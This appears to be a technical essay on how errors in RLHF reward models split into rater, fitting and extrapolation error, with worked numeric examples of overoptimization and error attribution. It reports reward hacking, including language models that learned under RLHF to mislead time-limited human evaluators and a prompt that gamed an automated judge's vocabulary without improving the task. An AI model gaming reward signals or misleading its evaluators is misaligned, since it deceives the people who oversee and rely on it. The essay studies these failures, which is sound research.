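# Rater error, fitting error and extrapolation error in learned reward models

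## How a reward model is learned and used

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a candidate answer and returns a single number estimating how good the answer is. Developers train it on human judgments of sample answers, then train a language model to produce answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described it as the primary way to fine-tune large language models before release. RLHF is useful because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when nobody could write down a rule for good answers, and the reward model can score millions of answers that no person will read. But because the language model learns from these scores, errors in them become errors in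 what it learns.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) give a small example of such an error in *RM-Bench*, a test set for reward models. The prompt concerns Schrödinger's cat, the physics thought experiment. One publicly available reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct answer, which said that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to a false version that replaced "superposition" with "entanglement", and 4.66 when that false version also had a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics.

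Several faults could have produced that ranking, and the scores 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66 are equally consistent with each. It may be rater error, where the people who judged the training answers preferred longer ones or missed mistakes of this kind, and the reward model accurately learned their judgments. It may be fitting error, where the raters' judgments were sound but too few, and longer answers happened to win more often in that small sample than they deserved. Or it may be extrapolation error, where there were plenty of judgments but none on anything much like a one-word physics mistake with a flourish attached, and the model applied a pattern from familiar answers to one where it fails.

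Errors like the one in the cat example also appear in benchmark tests. RM-Bench pairs right answers with wrong ones in three styles, from terse to long and formatted. In 2024, even leading reward models averaged 46.6% when style favoured the wrong answer, below the 50% expected from chance. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, found a similar pattern in a standard reward model they trained on a popular public preference dataset. It picked the right answer 87.6% of the time when the right answer was more elaborate, 70.6% when styles matched, and 42.4% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. These figures establish that style affects the model's choices, but they don't identify the source of its preference for elaborate answers.

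Asking people to judge the same answers helps a little in telling rater error from fitting error. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer or heavier with jargon, and found that reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the resulting pairs. In one pair, the human judges chose an answer with specific technical detail while the reward model scored a broad list of generalities higher, so the error there doesn't seem to come from the raters. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), the human evaluators were themselves misled. They had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage. They accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers the language model gave before RLHF, and 70.2% of those it gave after RLHF with a reward model trained on votes from the public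 comparison site Chatbot Arena. Neither study settles whether the reward model's errors came from its raters, because the judges were new recruits (or, for the vague answers, three of the researchers) and not the people whose labels had trained the model.

### From comparisons to a score

RLHF starts from a reference policy. A policy is a model that produces outputs, and the reference policy is the model before RLHF, usually a language model that has already learned to imitate human-written answers. Developers give it many prompts, sample two or more answers to each, and ask raters which answer is better.

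*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from a public dataset. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model's answer was "Jacob Zuma". Another's named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. It is correct, but it is also longer, more courteous and more careful, and the label does not record which of these qualities led the rater to prefer it. The reward model can learn which qualities to reward only from other pairs, in which these qualities do not all favor the same answer.

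To get from choices to scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score r and ties the probability of a choice to the difference between two scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The long false answer about the cat scores 4.66 and the correct one scores 4.48, a lead of 0.18. Since exp(−0.18) is about 0.835, the reward model's predicted probability that a rater would choose the false answer is 1/1.835, or roughly 54.5%.

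Training uses the formula to infer scores from raters' choices. Developers adjust the reward model to make those choices as probable as possible, which means maximizing the sum, over all pairs, of the logarithm of P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer). If 70 out of 100 raters pick answer a over answer b, the best fit to that pair alone puts a's score ln(70/30), or about 0.85, above b's, whether or not a is the better answer. The procedure estimates how people choose, so it estimates quality only to the extent that people choose well.

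The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change the result, and a score of 4.66 means nothing by itself. Liu, Shi and Sun explain that pairwise data can identify only relative rewards.

Developers usually build a reward model by replacing the last layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single number. The model computes this number from its internal representation of the prompt and the answer, so it can score text that no rater has judged. A lookup table of past judgments would make no errors on unfamiliar answers, but only because it could not score them.

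### Optimizing against the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which samples n answers from the reference policy, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. The language model doesn't change. But best-of-n ignores the margins between scores. The false cat answer leads the correct one by 0.18, which under Bradley-Terry means it would be preferred only slightly more than half the time, yet best-of-n ranks it higher whenever both are in the same batch.

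Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, raising the probability of outputs that score well. Left unchecked, it can carry the policy a long way from the text on which the reward model learned, so developers usually subtract a penalty for distance and maximize

average reward − τ × KL divergence from the reference policy

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. To compute the KL divergence, draw outputs from the trained policy, take for each the logarithm of its probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference policy, and average. The result is zero when the policies are identical. If the trained policy made each of its outputs about 2.7 times as probable as before, the divergence would be 1 nat, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

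The exact solution to this objective multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(r/τ) and rescales the results to sum to one. A weak penalty therefore magnifies small errors in the score. With τ = 1, the 0.18 lead raises the odds of the false cat answer over the correct one by a factor of 1.2; with τ = 0.1, the factor is exp(1.8), about 6. Practical algorithms such as proximal policy optimization only approximate this solution, but researchers can imitate it without any training. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, did so by sampling 8,192 answers per prompt and reweighting them.

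Best-of-n also moves the distribution of outputs, and there the distance has a formula:

KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.83 nats, and for n = 1,000 it is about 5.9. The formula can be derived by ranking every answer the reference policy might give on a scale from 0 (lowest score) to 1 (highest). A single sample is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale, while the best of n has density n·u^(n−1) at rank u. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected answers gives the formula. This derivation assumes that no two answers tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is, more generally, an upper bound.

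The KL divergence produced by best-of-n sampling doesn't depend on the quality of the reward model, so an excellent reward model and a useless one would move the outputs equally far at n = 16. KL divergence measures how far optimization has moved the policy, not whether the move improved the outputs. It is also a poor way to compare optimization methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimization.

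### Overoptimization

The fitted reward model is the one developers trained on the labels they have. An answer's true quality is how good it is by the standard the developers care about. As optimization proceeds, the fitted reward rises, while true quality typically rises, levels off, and then falls. Overoptimization is the last stage, when true quality falls as the fitted reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues traced this curve for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, in experiments where a fixed model supplied the labels in place of raters.

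A toy case reproduces the shape. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers are poor, 49% are good, and 1% are of a slick kind that is really no better than the poor ones. True quality is 1 for a good answer and 0 for the rest. The fitted reward model scores poor answers 0 and good answers 1, both correctly, and gives the slick ones 2. Best-of-n then yields these averages:

| n | Upper bound on KL divergence (nats) | Fitted reward | True quality |
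|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.07 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 1.83 | 1.15 | 0.85 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.47 | 0.53 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 1.92 | 0.08 |

Up to n = 8, selection mostly filters out poor answers. After that, hardly any poor answers are left, and each extra sample mainly adds another chance of drawing a slick answer that the reward model overrates. An error that affects one answer in a hundred would barely lower the reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs, but it decides nearly every output by n = 256.

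The slick answers could score 2 for any of three reasons, and the table and both curves would be the same in each case. First, raters may find the answers persuasive. Second, raters may see through them, but the labelled sample contained only three, and all three won their comparisons through careless clicks. Third, the sample may have contained none, and the model scored them by their resemblance to good answers. More labels of the same kind would help in the second case but not in the first.

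Gao and colleagues analyzed the case where the fitted reward equals true quality plus independent random noise, with both normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, half of any gain in fitted reward is a gain in true quality and half is noise, and true quality keeps rising as selection gets stronger. So if the curve of true quality turns down, this simple kind of noise can't be the whole explanation. Fitting error remains possible, because too few labels can also lead a reward model to consistently over- or undervalue a feature such as length, and selecting on that mistake can lower true quality.

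Outside a toy or synthetic experiment, nobody has true-quality scores. Developers usually estimate them by asking raters again. If those raters overrate slick answers, their approval rises along with the fitted reward and hides any fall in true quality. Wen and colleagues, who could check answers against a key, saw something close to this with the Chatbot Arena reward model. Human approval rose by 9.4 percentage points while correctness barely changed. Gao and colleagues say that their curves leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

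The evidence in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" suggests that a KL penalty neither identifies what is wrong with a reward model nor does much to fix it. In the paper's reinforcement-learning runs, the penalty acted like early stopping. The policy stopped sooner along the same curve of true quality against divergence, and the curve did not rise. According to the paper, this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

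An overoptimized policy has become better at earning reward on new prompts as well as old ones. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones from the same task. He says it is an open research question which training errors cause the failures of overoptimization. The candidates he lists include a reward model that cannot represent the raters' preferences, a reward model that has overfitted its labels, and faults in the policy's own training.

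The source of a reward error is no easier to identify in deployed systems. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why the company's models had begun to mention goblins so often. It traces the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. OpenAI did not say whether it had learned the signal from human judgments, or whether raters had liked these words or the signal had picked them up by accident. It removed the signal and filtered the training data, and removing the signal did not require knowing what had gone wrong with it, as repairing it would have.

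## Writing the gap as a sum of three errors

To repair a faulty reward signal, developers need to know how much each of the three errors contributes to a wrong score. This becomes a matter of arithmetic once every output has four scores:

- q, its true quality.
- h, its rater-implied reward: the score it would get from unlimited judgments by these raters under these conditions.
- m, its score from the large-sample reward model, which is the model that the same training would give with unlimited labels on the same kind of outputs.
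- f, its score from the fitted reward model, also called the proxy.

Of the four, developers can read off only f. The total error is f − q, and it is the sum of the steps from q to h, from h to m, and from m to f:

f − q = (f − m) + (m − h) + (h − q)

On the right, m and h each occur once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, and the equation holds for every output. The term h − q is rater error, m − h is extrapolation error, and f − m is fitting error. The equation would hold with any two numbers in place of h and m, but these two are useful because the three differences have different causes and take different measurements to detect. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) mentions all three sources in one sentence, which says that a reward model comes from a finite sample, that the labels are imperfect, and that the outputs the model must score change as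 optimization proceeds.

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, with these scores:

| Output | q | h | m | f | Fitting error (f − m) | Extrapolation error (m − h) | Rater error (h − q) | Gap (f − q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| D | −1.0 | −1.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.8 |

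B is the best answer. C is worthless but persuasive, so the raters overrate it, and by chance the small sample of labels overstates its quality even more. The raters would see at once that D is harmful, but it is absent from the labelled data because the reference policy rarely gives it. The policy gives A 50% of the time, B 30%, C 19.9% and D 0.1%.

A policy that maximizes f always outputs D. Its gap of 2.8 consists of 0.3 fitting error, 2.5 extrapolation error and no rater error.

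### Which mistakes belong to which term

Random labelling mistakes belong to fitting error, because their effect on the ranking fades as labels accumulate. However, they shrink the lead of one answer over another no matter how many labels developers collect. Suppose careful raters would prefer one answer to another 90% of the time, but a fifth of all clicks are random. The recorded share is then 82%, and the lead under the Bradley-Terry model shrinks from 2.20 to 1.52. If random clicks are equally common on every pair, the shrinkage doesn't change the order of the answers, and rescaling h removes most of it.

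Some mistakes look random but don't average out as labels accumulate, so they produce rater error. Casper and colleagues describe a choice between a plain option, which raters always value at 1, and a subtler one, which they value at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%, when they overlook its merits. The subtler option has the higher average value, 4 against 1, but it loses 60% of comparisons. Even with unlimited labels, the learned reward would be higher for the plain option by ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

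The definition of h includes the phrase "under these conditions" because h depends on the labelling procedure as well as on who the raters are. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that a person's judgments may change with their state while labelling, and that the reward model then learns an average over the states in the data. If tired raters produced much of the dataset, for example, more labels from equally tired raters would reproduce the effect of tiredness, so that effect counts as rater error. Shorter work shifts would change h, even with the same raters.

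The reward model may also be too simple to represent the raters' judgments, in which case it will get some answers wrong even with unlimited labels on exactly those answers. This misfit is part of m − h, along with the error from extrapolating to answers like D. The name "extrapolation error" fits the second better, but they share a term because more labels on the original outputs would fix neither.

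Learning theory splits error in a similar way. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026), a survey, separates approximation error (the limits of what the network can represent), statistical error (from measuring the loss on a finite sample), and optimization error (the training algorithm's failure to find the best fit to that sample). Approximation error corresponds to part of m − h, and statistical error to most of f − m. Optimization error contributes to both differences, since some of it would persist with unlimited labels and some would not. This split has no term for h − q, because it takes the target behind the labels as given.

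Casper and colleagues note that many different reward functions can fit the same preference data, even with infinite data. So unlimited labels on A, B and C would not determine m's score for D, which would depend on details of training, including the random seed. Defining m precisely therefore requires fixing the seed or averaging over many training runs. Otherwise, part of D's error can move between the fitting and extrapolation terms from one run to the next.

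### A common zero and scale

Subtracting scores makes sense only if they share a zero and a unit, and preference data doesn't fix either one. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so the zero can be set separately for each prompt. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, likewise notes that the average gap between proxy and true reward changes with the proxy's units and offset. Doubling every f in the table would not change the ranking or the chosen output, but it would raise D's fitting error from 0.3 to 2.1.

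Gao and colleagues dealt with this by shifting each reward model so that the initial policy's average reward was zero. They scaled the scores of the model that stood in for the raters to a variance of one, and rescaled each proxy so that its predicted probabilities matched that model's as closely as possible. With human raters, the log-odds of their choices are a natural unit for h, m and f. True quality has no such unit, so the designers have to define one, for instance by asking how often an ideal judge would choose each answer.

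The choice of zero can also move error from one term to another. If we shift every score in the table so that the reference policy averages zero, D's gap becomes 2.54, with 0.26 fitting error, 2.50 extrapolation error and −0.22 rater error. The rater error is negative because the raters overrate the reference policy's answers by 0.22 on average but don't overrate D. Wahi suggests reporting the gap minus its value at the base policy, which here also gives 2.54.

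One way to avoid the problem is to look only at order, which requires no zero or unit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) does this by defining misspecification as the proxy's failure to preserve the true preference ordering. But then it makes no difference whether f gives D a score of 1.8 or 180, and an ordering can't be divided into parts that add up.

### Cancellation and averages

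A small gap doesn't imply small errors. The gap on B is only 0.1 because a fitting error of −0.1 cancels half of a rater error of 0.2. Collecting more labels would remove the fitting error and double the gap. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) averages the absolute value of the gap, so an overrated output can't offset an underrated one. However, the absolute values of the separate errors no longer add up to the total. For B they add up to 0.3, while the gap is 0.1.

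The identity also holds for averages, since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. But the result depends heavily on which outputs one averages over:

| Outputs averaged over | Fitting error | Extrapolation error | Rater error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Policy that maximizes f | 0.30 | 2.50 | 0 | 2.80 |

Rater error accounts for about 84% of the gap on the reference policy's answers and none of the gap on the optimized policy's. Best-of-n sampling passes through an intermediate stage at n = 16, where the best sample is C about 96% of the time. C's gap consists of 0.6 fitting error and 0.8 rater error. At n = 4,096, the best sample is D about 98% of the time. The main source of error changes as optimization gets stronger, even though the scores in the table stay the same. Finding out what is wrong with an optimized policy's rewards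 requires averaging over that policy's own outputs.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, uses this comparison to define the "reward-model generalization gap", the mismatch between how well the model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the optimized policy's outputs. This gap can be large even when the outputs are familiar. If optimization moves the policy from A to C, predictions get worse because f ranks C above B and the raters don't, even though the raters had seen both.

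### What to measure for each term

To measure rater error, researchers need better judgments of the same outputs. They can give experts more time or an answer key, as Wen and colleagues did, and compare the results with many ordinary judgments. The better judges would score C at 0, and the ordinary raters would score it at 0.8. Researchers can't detect this difference from the ordinary labels alone, because those labels are evidence about h, not q.

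Collecting more labels of the same kind, from the same raters and on the same distribution of outputs, reduces fitting error. As the sample grows, f approaches m. In the example, C would fall from 1.4 to 0.8, while D would fall from 1.8 to 1.5 and stay there, which is still far too high.

Measuring extrapolation error requires fresh labels on the policy's outputs. The same raters score D at −1. The difference between this score and f is 2.8, which includes 0.3 of fitting error, so researchers need a larger sample to measure the fitting error before they can use the fresh labels to isolate m − h. They also have to keep these labels out of training while they measure, because training on them would change the kind of outputs the reward model learns from, and therefore change m.

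Asking better judges about the policy's outputs measures the whole gap, f − q, including rater error. On D, better judges and ordinary raters would both find a discrepancy of 2.8. On C, better judges would find 1.4 and ordinary raters only 0.6, and the difference of 0.8 is the rater error.

### Dividing up the loss in quality

Designers usually care less about the gap in scores than about how far the chosen output falls short of the best one available. Liu and colleagues call this shortfall in true utility the relevant quantity for reward hacking. In the example, a policy that outputs D instead of B loses 1.2 − (−1.0) = 2.2 in quality, while the gap on D is 2.8.

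These two quantities can change independently. Adding the same constant to every proxy score widens the gap but doesn't change which output scores highest. Wahi reports a less trivial case from a production system. A revised prompt raised an automated judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge scored highly, but the system's precision at identifying defects, its actual task, stayed the same.

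An extra error can even help. Suppose the policy can produce only A, B and C. f gives C 1.4 and B 1.3, so the policy picks C. If another mistake raised B's score by 0.2, the policy would pick B instead. The gap on B would triple, from 0.1 to 0.3, but the loss would disappear. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts reward errors by their effect on training instead of their size. One harmful kind that is easy to overlook gives a bad output a proxy reward above the policy's current average but below that of the best output. Training can stall near such an output on its way to better ones, so the error can do harm even if the policy doesn't end up there.

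The relation between the gap and the loss can be written exactly:

q(B) − q(D) = [f(D) − q(D)] − [f(B) − q(B)] − [f(D) − f(B)]

In numbers, this is 2.2 = 2.8 − 0.1 − 0.5. The first two brackets are gaps, and each splits into three errors. The last bracket is D's lead over B in fitted reward, which depends on all the errors together. A policy picks the output with the highest score, so an error affects its choice only by changing which output scores highest, and that depends on the other errors too.

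Before the extra mistake, the policy limited to A, B and C picks C and loses 1.2. Subtracting only the rater error from every f gives B a score of 1.1 and C 0.6, while subtracting only the fitting error gives B 1.4 and C 0.8. In both cases the policy switches to B and recovers the full 1.2, so the two recoveries add up to 2.4, twice the loss. If one team corrected the raters and another corrected the shortage of labels, each could truthfully report having solved the whole problem.

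With D available, the opposite happens, and correcting one error at a time recovers too little:

| Errors removed | Output chosen | Quality recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | D | 0 |
| Fitting | D | 0 |
| Extrapolation | C | 1.0 |
| Rater and fitting | D | 0 |
| Rater and extrapolation | B | 2.2 |
| Fitting and extrapolation | B | 2.2 |
| All three | B | 2.2 |

The three single corrections recover 1.0 of the lost 2.2 between them. The other 1.2 comes back only when the extrapolation error goes together with at least one of the others. (This is bookkeeping, not a forecast. Actually hiring better raters would produce new labels, and so a new m and a new f.)

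Economists face the same difficulty when dividing an outcome such as inequality among several causes. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* that when causes interact, their contributions depend on the order in which one removes them. They recommend averaging each cause's contribution over every possible order, a solution Shorrocks (2013) developed for inequality in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*. This average is the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. According to Audoly and colleagues, it is the only rule whose shares add up to the total, don't depend on the order, give nothing to a cause that never matters, and are linear in the outcome.

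Three errors can be put in six orders. Extrapolation error comes first in two of them and recovers 1.0 in each. In each of the other four it recovers 2.2, so its share is (2 × 1.0 + 4 × 2.2)/6 = 1.8. Rater error recovers 1.2 when it comes second, after extrapolation error, and nothing in the other five orders, so its share is 1.2/6 = 0.2. Fitting error also has a share of 0.2, by the same calculation, and the three shares add up to 2.2.

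Rater error accounts for 0.2 of the loss here even though the raters are exactly right about D, because their opinion of C matters once the policy no longer picks D. The shares also depend on how the errors are grouped. If fitting and extrapolation error are merged into one "model error", there are only two orders in which to remove the errors, and removing rater error recovers nothing in either. Model error then gets the whole 2.2 and rater error gets zero, although every score is the same as before.

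*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) similarly uses the Shapley value to divide the change in a model's performance from a source dataset to a target dataset among the distribution shifts that might have caused it. As with the reward errors, the shares depend on the list of candidate causes. Once the scores have a common zero and scale, the score gap splits exactly into the three errors, but the loss in quality has no unique split. A claim that raters cause some percentage of overoptimization is incomplete unless it specifies the quantity being divided, the policy, the grouping of errors and the rule for assigning shares.

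### Other ways of dividing the error

Gao and colleagues distinguish two sources of overoptimization. The reward model can differ from the labels (f − h here), and the labels can differ from what people actually want (h − q). This split keeps rater error separate but combines fitting error and extrapolation error. D's gap becomes 2.8 plus 0, and developers can't tell from those two numbers whether they need more labels or different ones.

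The same paper also sorts failures by mechanism, using a taxonomy of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being useful when it becomes a target. "Regressional" failures come from selecting on noise. "Extremal" failures come from moving to outputs where a familiar pattern, such as longer answers being better, no longer holds. "Causal" failures occur when the proxy rewards something that accompanies quality but doesn't produce it. Gao and colleagues expect extremal failures to cause most of the eventual fall in true quality, though they infer this from the shape of their curves, not from separate measurements of each mechanism. Regressional failures resemble fitting error and extremal failures resemble extrapolation error, but the match is only approximate, partly because noise can come from a small sample or from features that would remain noisy in a large one.

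Casper and colleagues organize problems by the stage at which they arise: collecting feedback, training the reward model, training the policy, or training both together. Their scheme covers more than the identity does. A policy can misbehave in deployment even if every reward it received in training was correct, in which case f − q is zero on the rewarded outputs and there is no gap to split. But the feedback stage alone includes all three types of error: raters who miss flaws (rater error), budgets that limit the number of good labels (fitting error), and conversations that don't match those in deployment (extrapolation error). The scheme also doesn't quantify any of these errors.

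Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, do give sizes, or at least upper limits. They consider the difference between the objective that developers compute for a policy and the one they would compute with the target reward and perfect averages. Their bound on this difference has three parts:

- Sampling error, from evaluating the policy on finitely many prompts and answers.
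- Reward shift error, from the difference between the learned reward and the target reward on the policy's outputs.
- KL clipping error, from capping extreme values in the KL penalty.

Despite the name, sampling error here isn't fitting error. It depends on how many prompts and answers developers use to evaluate the policy, and not on how many labels trained the reward model. KL clipping error concerns the penalty and has no counterpart in f − q. All three errors in the identity therefore fall under reward shift, for which Tang and colleagues prove

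|average reward error on the policy's outputs| ≤ coverage coefficient × root-mean-square reward error on the training distribution

The coverage coefficient measures how far the policy has moved from the outputs the reward model learned from. It is the root mean square, over the training distribution, of the ratio of each output's probability under the policy to its probability in the training distribution. Tang and colleagues also bound this coefficient by a product of two factors, one for new prompts and one for new answers. m − h doesn't make this distinction.

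The bound has no separate term for rater error. The reward error on the training distribution includes fitting error and misfit, and it also includes rater error if the target reward is true quality. If the target is the raters' own judgment, the bound omits rater error. Unfamiliar outputs enter the bound through a multiplier that magnifies the other errors.

In the four-output example, with true quality as the target, the root-mean-square error on the reference policy's answers is about 0.64. For a policy that always outputs D, which the reference policy produces with probability one in a thousand, the coverage coefficient is the square root of 1,000, or about 31.6. The bound is therefore about 20, while the actual gap is 2.8. Tang and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1. After rescaling to that range, the bound is about 7, although the error cannot exceed 1. If the reference policy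 could never produce D, the coefficient would be infinite.

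## Measuring what raters get wrong

Raters who compare the same two answers often disagree, and the recorded labels don't show why. A rater may have made a random error, such as misreading an answer or clicking the wrong button. Many raters may share a weakness, such as trusting fluent prose, and make a systematic error whenever a fluent answer is false. Raters may also disagree because their preferences differ, in which case nobody is wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too verbose.

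Slips count as fitting error, and systematic mistakes count as rater error. Differences in taste are harder to classify. If the designers want answers that suit the average user, and the raters' tastes are typical, averaging their labels gives the right result. If the raters' tastes differ from the users', the labels contain rater error.

Asking raters why they disagreed is one way to separate errors from valid differences in interpretation. The annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, did this for their own labels. At first they agreed exactly on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside cases where they accepted both answers as correct, agreement was at least 72% on every question. They attributed most of the remaining disagreements to different but valid readings of a comment. People may find it harder to explain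 why they preferred one answer to another than to explain a toxicity label. The method also misses mistakes that all the annotators share, because these produce no disagreement.

### Voting and agreement

Developers often collect several labels per pair and keep the majority choice. Suppose that on an ordinary pair each rater picks the correct answer 80% of the time and slips at random otherwise. On a deceptive pair, the wrong answer is persuasive, and each rater picks the correct one only 30% of the time. On a matter of taste, neither answer is correct and 60% of people prefer the shorter one. If raters judge independently, the majority vote comes out like this:

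| Raters voting | Ordinary pair: correct answer wins | Deceptive pair: correct answer wins | Matter of taste: shorter answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 21.6% | 64.8% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 16.3% | 68.3% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 7.8% | 75.3% |

With three raters, the majority picks the correct answer in the ordinary pair if all three pick it (0.8³ = 0.512) or exactly two do (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), a total of 89.6%. In the deceptive pair, where each rater has a 0.3 chance of being right, the total is 21.6%, so voting makes the label less accurate than a single rater's. When the choice is a matter of taste, voting exaggerates the majority's preference. If 60% of people prefer the shorter answer, a reward model trained on the votes of eleven-person panels would predict that 75% do.

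Agreement between raters is a poor guide to accuracy. Two raters who are each right 80% of the time agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of labels, and so do two raters who are each wrong 80% of the time. Consistency over time has the same limitation. *SciArena* (2025), a platform where researchers compare AI answers about scientific literature, had experts repeat some of their own judgments after at least two weeks. It took their stable preferences as a sign that momentary bias had not influenced them. Stable preferences are decent evidence against random slips, but they don't rule out a consistent bias, such as favoring confident prose every time.

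Inconsistency isn't always random either. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that it leaned in a particular direction in two RLHF datasets. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Errors equally likely in both directions would not usually move an average that far. They also argue that some labels express no preference, because people tend to answer questions even when they have no opinion. The remaining annotators may still be consistently wrong, and those removed may have differed in their views as well as their consistency.

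### Why labels alone cannot identify rater error

Labels are evidence only about h, the rater-implied reward, so they are compatible with any true quality q if the raters' error is h − q. In the four-output example, h is 0.8 for answer C. The answer's true quality could be 0, with raters overrating it by 0.8, or it could be 0.8, with no rater error.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They consider a program designed to infer what a person wants from their behaviour. They model the person as a reward function R, which represents the person's wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The program receives only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Even with complete data on what the person would do in every situation, any reward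 function fits, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour.

That planner looks like a cheat, and the usual remedy in machine learning would be to prefer simple explanations. Most of the paper is about why this fails. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and they construct three absurd explanations that are about as short as any can be:

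- The person wants nothing and behaves this way anyway.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always fails.

Each explanation takes little more than a description of the behaviour itself. Simplicity also can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. If we take a sensible explanation, reverse the sign of its reward and have the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the behaviour is identical and the description is hardly longer.

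Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which behaviour is biased and by how much. This claim is weaker because they support it with qualitative arguments rather than a proof, and a complicated explanation might still be the shortest one for complicated behaviour. The mirror-image result does not depend on this claim.

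A poker hand illustrates why a choice alone may not reveal the goal behind it. Alice has a full house, and only four tens would beat it. Bob is unlikely to have them, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. If she wants to win money, she may have called because she worked out the odds from the cards. If she wants Bob to win, to flatter him, she may have called because his confidence convinced her that he had the tens. The same call fits two opposite goals, depending on what she believes about Bob's hand. Similarly, a rater who picks a long answer may value length, or may value correctness and have mistaken length for a sign of it.

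We could learn more about Alice by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice, but point out that it relies on assumptions about how people's goals relate to their behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" and say that we can't learn them from observation alone.

How much this matters for reward models depends on how the designers define q. The theorem applies in full if q is what the raters really want, but if q is whether a program runs correctly, designers can check this without consulting the raters.

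### Assumptions that restore identification

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests two ways around the impossibility result. The first learns a person's biases from tasks where their goal is known, then uses those biases to infer their goals on other tasks. The second assumes that people are close to optimal, which rules out the mirror-image explanation that they want the opposite of what they appear to pursue. Both also require people to plan in the same way on similar tasks.

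The tests used simulated agents moving around a grid, including short-sighted agents, overconfident ones, and ones that a small nearby reward could divert from a larger one. Learning an agent's biases could give better results than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network that learned them was an inexact planner, and its planning errors reduced accuracy more than learning the biases improved it.

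The same idea works for preference labels, at least in principle. Suppose raters compare correct and incorrect maths answers, and developers have the answer key. Raters pick the correct answer 90% of the time when it is longer and 60% of the time when it is shorter. In log-odds, the unit of Bradley-Terry scores, these are leads of 2.20 and 0.41. If correctness and length contribute separately to the lead, correctness adds the average of the two, 1.30, and being longer adds half the difference, 0.90. Now suppose 70% of raters prefer the longer of two essays that have no answer key, which is a lead of 0.85. Subtracting 0.90 for length leaves −0.05, so the essays are about equally good.

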